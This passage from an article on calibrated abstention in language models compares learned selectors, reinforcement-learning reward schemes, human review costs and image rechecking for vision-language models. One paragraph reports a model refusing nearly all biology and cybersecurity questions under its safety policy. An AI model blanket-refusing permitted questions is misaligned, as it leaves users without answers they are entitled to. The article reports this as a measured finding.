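| Selector, 85% threshold | 20.9% | 11.3% |

At the 65% threshold, the filter and the selector answered almost the same share of questions, but the selector made far fewer errors. The selector was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779 for the filter, so the improvement did not come from trading coverage for accuracy. At the 85% threshold, the filter released only two answers, both right. Across both thresholds, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the pooled error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%.

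Reinforcement learning mostly moved the model along its existing trade-off between answering more questions and getting fewer wrong. When the prompt stated the threshold, the untrained model answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. The four trained variants answered between 28 and 46% and got 22 to 31% of those wrong. Their results lie close to a straight line between two results for the untrained model, one with an uncalibrated filter (71% answered, 36% wrong) and one with the calibrated filter (20% answered, 23% wrong).

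Terven and colleagues identify one difficulty in the training method, which compares eight sampled responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If none of the eight is an abstention, a penalty for answering applies equally to all of them and cancels out, so the model gets no signal to abstain. The comparison between the two approaches is not quite fair, because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning runs used 504. On the other hand, a selector run took less than 40 minutes and a reinforcement learning run took about two hours.

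The selector had less success on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. It still ranked answers better than the filter, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, and cut the error rate from 64% to 43%. But its score stayed below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The better ranking improved the curve, but Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, which put the threshold at the wrong point on the curve for NQ-Open. Only 54% of the answers it accepted at the 65% threshold were marked right. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently from the answer key, though the score was still slightly negative after a partial review by hand.

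*CalibraRL*, also from October, trains models that answer from retrieved documents. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, started from TruthRL, an earlier method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They made two changes:

- A wrong answer loses more if the model gave it a high probability. At a confidence of 0.9 it loses 1.41 points, and at 0.5 it loses 1.13.
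- The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If three other attempts all gave wrong answers, abstaining earns 0.44 points. If all three were right, it loses 0.44.

Their published averages over three sets of questions imply these results:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompting only | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42 | 20 | 37 |
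| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompting only | 39 | 35 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 38 | 23 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CalibraRL | 40 | 19 | 41 |

Both methods improved greatly on prompting. Compared with TruthRL, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones with Qwen, a real improvement at that level of coverage. With Llama, it gave up about six right answers to avoid six wrong ones, which looks like a move along the curve and is worthwhile only if an error loses more than 1 point. Zhang and colleagues report higher precision for both models, but precision usually rises when a model answers fewer questions. We can't tell whether the rest of either curve improved from one measurement per model.

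### Where the silence falls

A single threshold causes more abstentions in some subjects than in others, because models' confidence varies by subject. The learned selector answered 31% of the TriviaQA questions but 9.5% of those from NQ-Open, and the model trained on ranking answered 3% of the medical questions. Lowering the threshold for medicine would produce more answers but also more errors, which do more harm there.

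Safety policies cause another kind of abstention. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Better confidence scores would not reduce these refusals. In its June tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) let the system hand such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. The user then gets an answer, but from a model that may know less.

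### Alternatives to silence

"I don't know" is seldom the only safe reply. Suppose a model is asked where Jon Fosse was born, and it gives Haugesund a 60% chance and Norway a 95% chance. The right town is worth 1 point to the user, the right country 0.4, and a false statement loses 3. A guess marked as unreliable is worth 0.7 if right and loses only 0.5 if wrong, because the user will check it.

| Reply | Chance of being right | Expected score |
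|---|---|---|
| Haugesund | 60% | −0.6 |
| Possibly Haugesund, but check | 60% | 0.22 |
| Norway | 95% | 0.23 |
| I don't know | – | 0 |

Here, the less specific answer or the labelled guess is better than abstaining, even though the plain answer is worse. Benchmark scores often don't reflect this. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues classify "25" as partly correct, which earns no more than an abstention. Training on such a score doesn't reward a model for giving a rounded figure instead of abstaining when it is unsure of the decimal.

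A labelled guess is useful only if the label is accurate and the reader acts on it. When Zong and colleagues made GPT-5 mini reveal the answers it had withheld under their I-CALM prompt, only about one in five was right. Labelling those guesses "probably" would mislead readers, and "20% likely" would be more accurate. A guess that unlikely to be right is mainly useful as something to look up.

Referring a claim to a person makes sense when the check costs less than the harm it prevents. Luo and colleagues intend people to review the questions their model abstains on, but at 3% coverage that would be 97 of every 100 medical questions. In the running example, the strict setting sends reviewers more claims than the middle one, and a larger share of them are true. The middle setting withholds 310 claims, of which 70 are true, so a reviewer makes about 4.4 checks for each true claim recovered.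 The strict setting withholds 565, of which 280 are true, so each takes about two checks. At £2 a check, recovering a true claim costs about £9 with the middle setting and £4 with the strict one, though the total bill rises from £620 to £1,130. These figures assume the reviewer makes no mistakes.

### Looking again before abstaining

A system can recover a withheld answer by gathering more evidence, without a human reviewer. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Look Again Before You Abstain* (June 2026) with models that describe images. They used 1,440 claims that an object appears in a photograph, half of them false. Their score measures how much the probability the model assigns to a claim falls when a black image replaces the photograph. A claim the model would make just as readily without the photograph gets a low score.

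With LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, the system asserted only 18% of claims when at most 5% of those it asserted could be false. Part of this loss was unavoidable, since by Kotte's formula the system could have asserted at most about 53% at that limit, even with a perfect score. But it still withheld most of the true claims. Raising the limit to 20% increased the share of claims asserted to only 40%.

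Xu and colleagues therefore added a third option for borderline claims. The system zooms in on five parts of the photograph, scores the claim again for each, and accepts or withholds it based on the highest score. If a small dog is in one corner, for example, it should be much easier to see in one of the enlarged views.

Keeping the highest of several scores can only raise a claim's score, even when the claim is false, so a threshold chosen before the extra looks is too low. The researchers tested this on 3,000 photographs with one claim each, over 300 random splits into calibration and test sets. The first three rows of the table give the coverage each method could certify with the Clopper-Pearson bound.

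| | 5% limit on errors | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention only | 14% | 23% | 28% |
| Looking again at every claim | 7% | 22% | 41% |
| Looking again at borderline claims | 6% | 32% | 42% |
| Looking again with the old threshold (no guarantee) | 47% | 60% | 80% |

Rechecking borderline claims raised certified coverage from 23% to 32% at the 10% error limit when the threshold was chosen on the new scores. This took only about two extra model passes per claim. Rechecking every claim did not help at that limit, because it also raised the scores of more false claims. Reusing the old threshold gave the highest coverage but exceeded the error limit in every split.

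At the 5% limit, looking again lowered certified coverage from 14% to 6%, because correcting for the choice among 119 combinations of threshold and borderline range made the bound stricter. Abstention alone would certify only 4% under the same correction. A developer with a 5% target would have done better to use the simpler system, or to choose the borderline range on separate data.

Where extra looks at the photograph helped, they improved the ranking of claims rather than just trading false acceptances against abstentions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 with zooms on a fixed grid, and to 0.88 when a second model chose where to zoom. The right kind of evidence depends on the claim. Blacking out the photograph hardly helps to check whether a cup is to the left of a plate, because both objects vanish. Comparing the photograph with its mirror image works better, because flipping the image makes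 a true claim about left and right false. This comparison raised AUROC on such claims from 0.57 to 0.77. Turning the image upside down to check "above" and "below" did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), probably because the model had seen few upside-down scenes.

The researchers also had LLaVA-1.5 write free-form descriptions of 1,563 photographs and checked one claim from each. About 21% of these claims were false. At the 10% limit, looking again raised certified coverage from 24% to 34%. At 20%, it made no meaningful difference because most claims could pass anyway. At 5%, both methods could certify only a negligible share of the claims.
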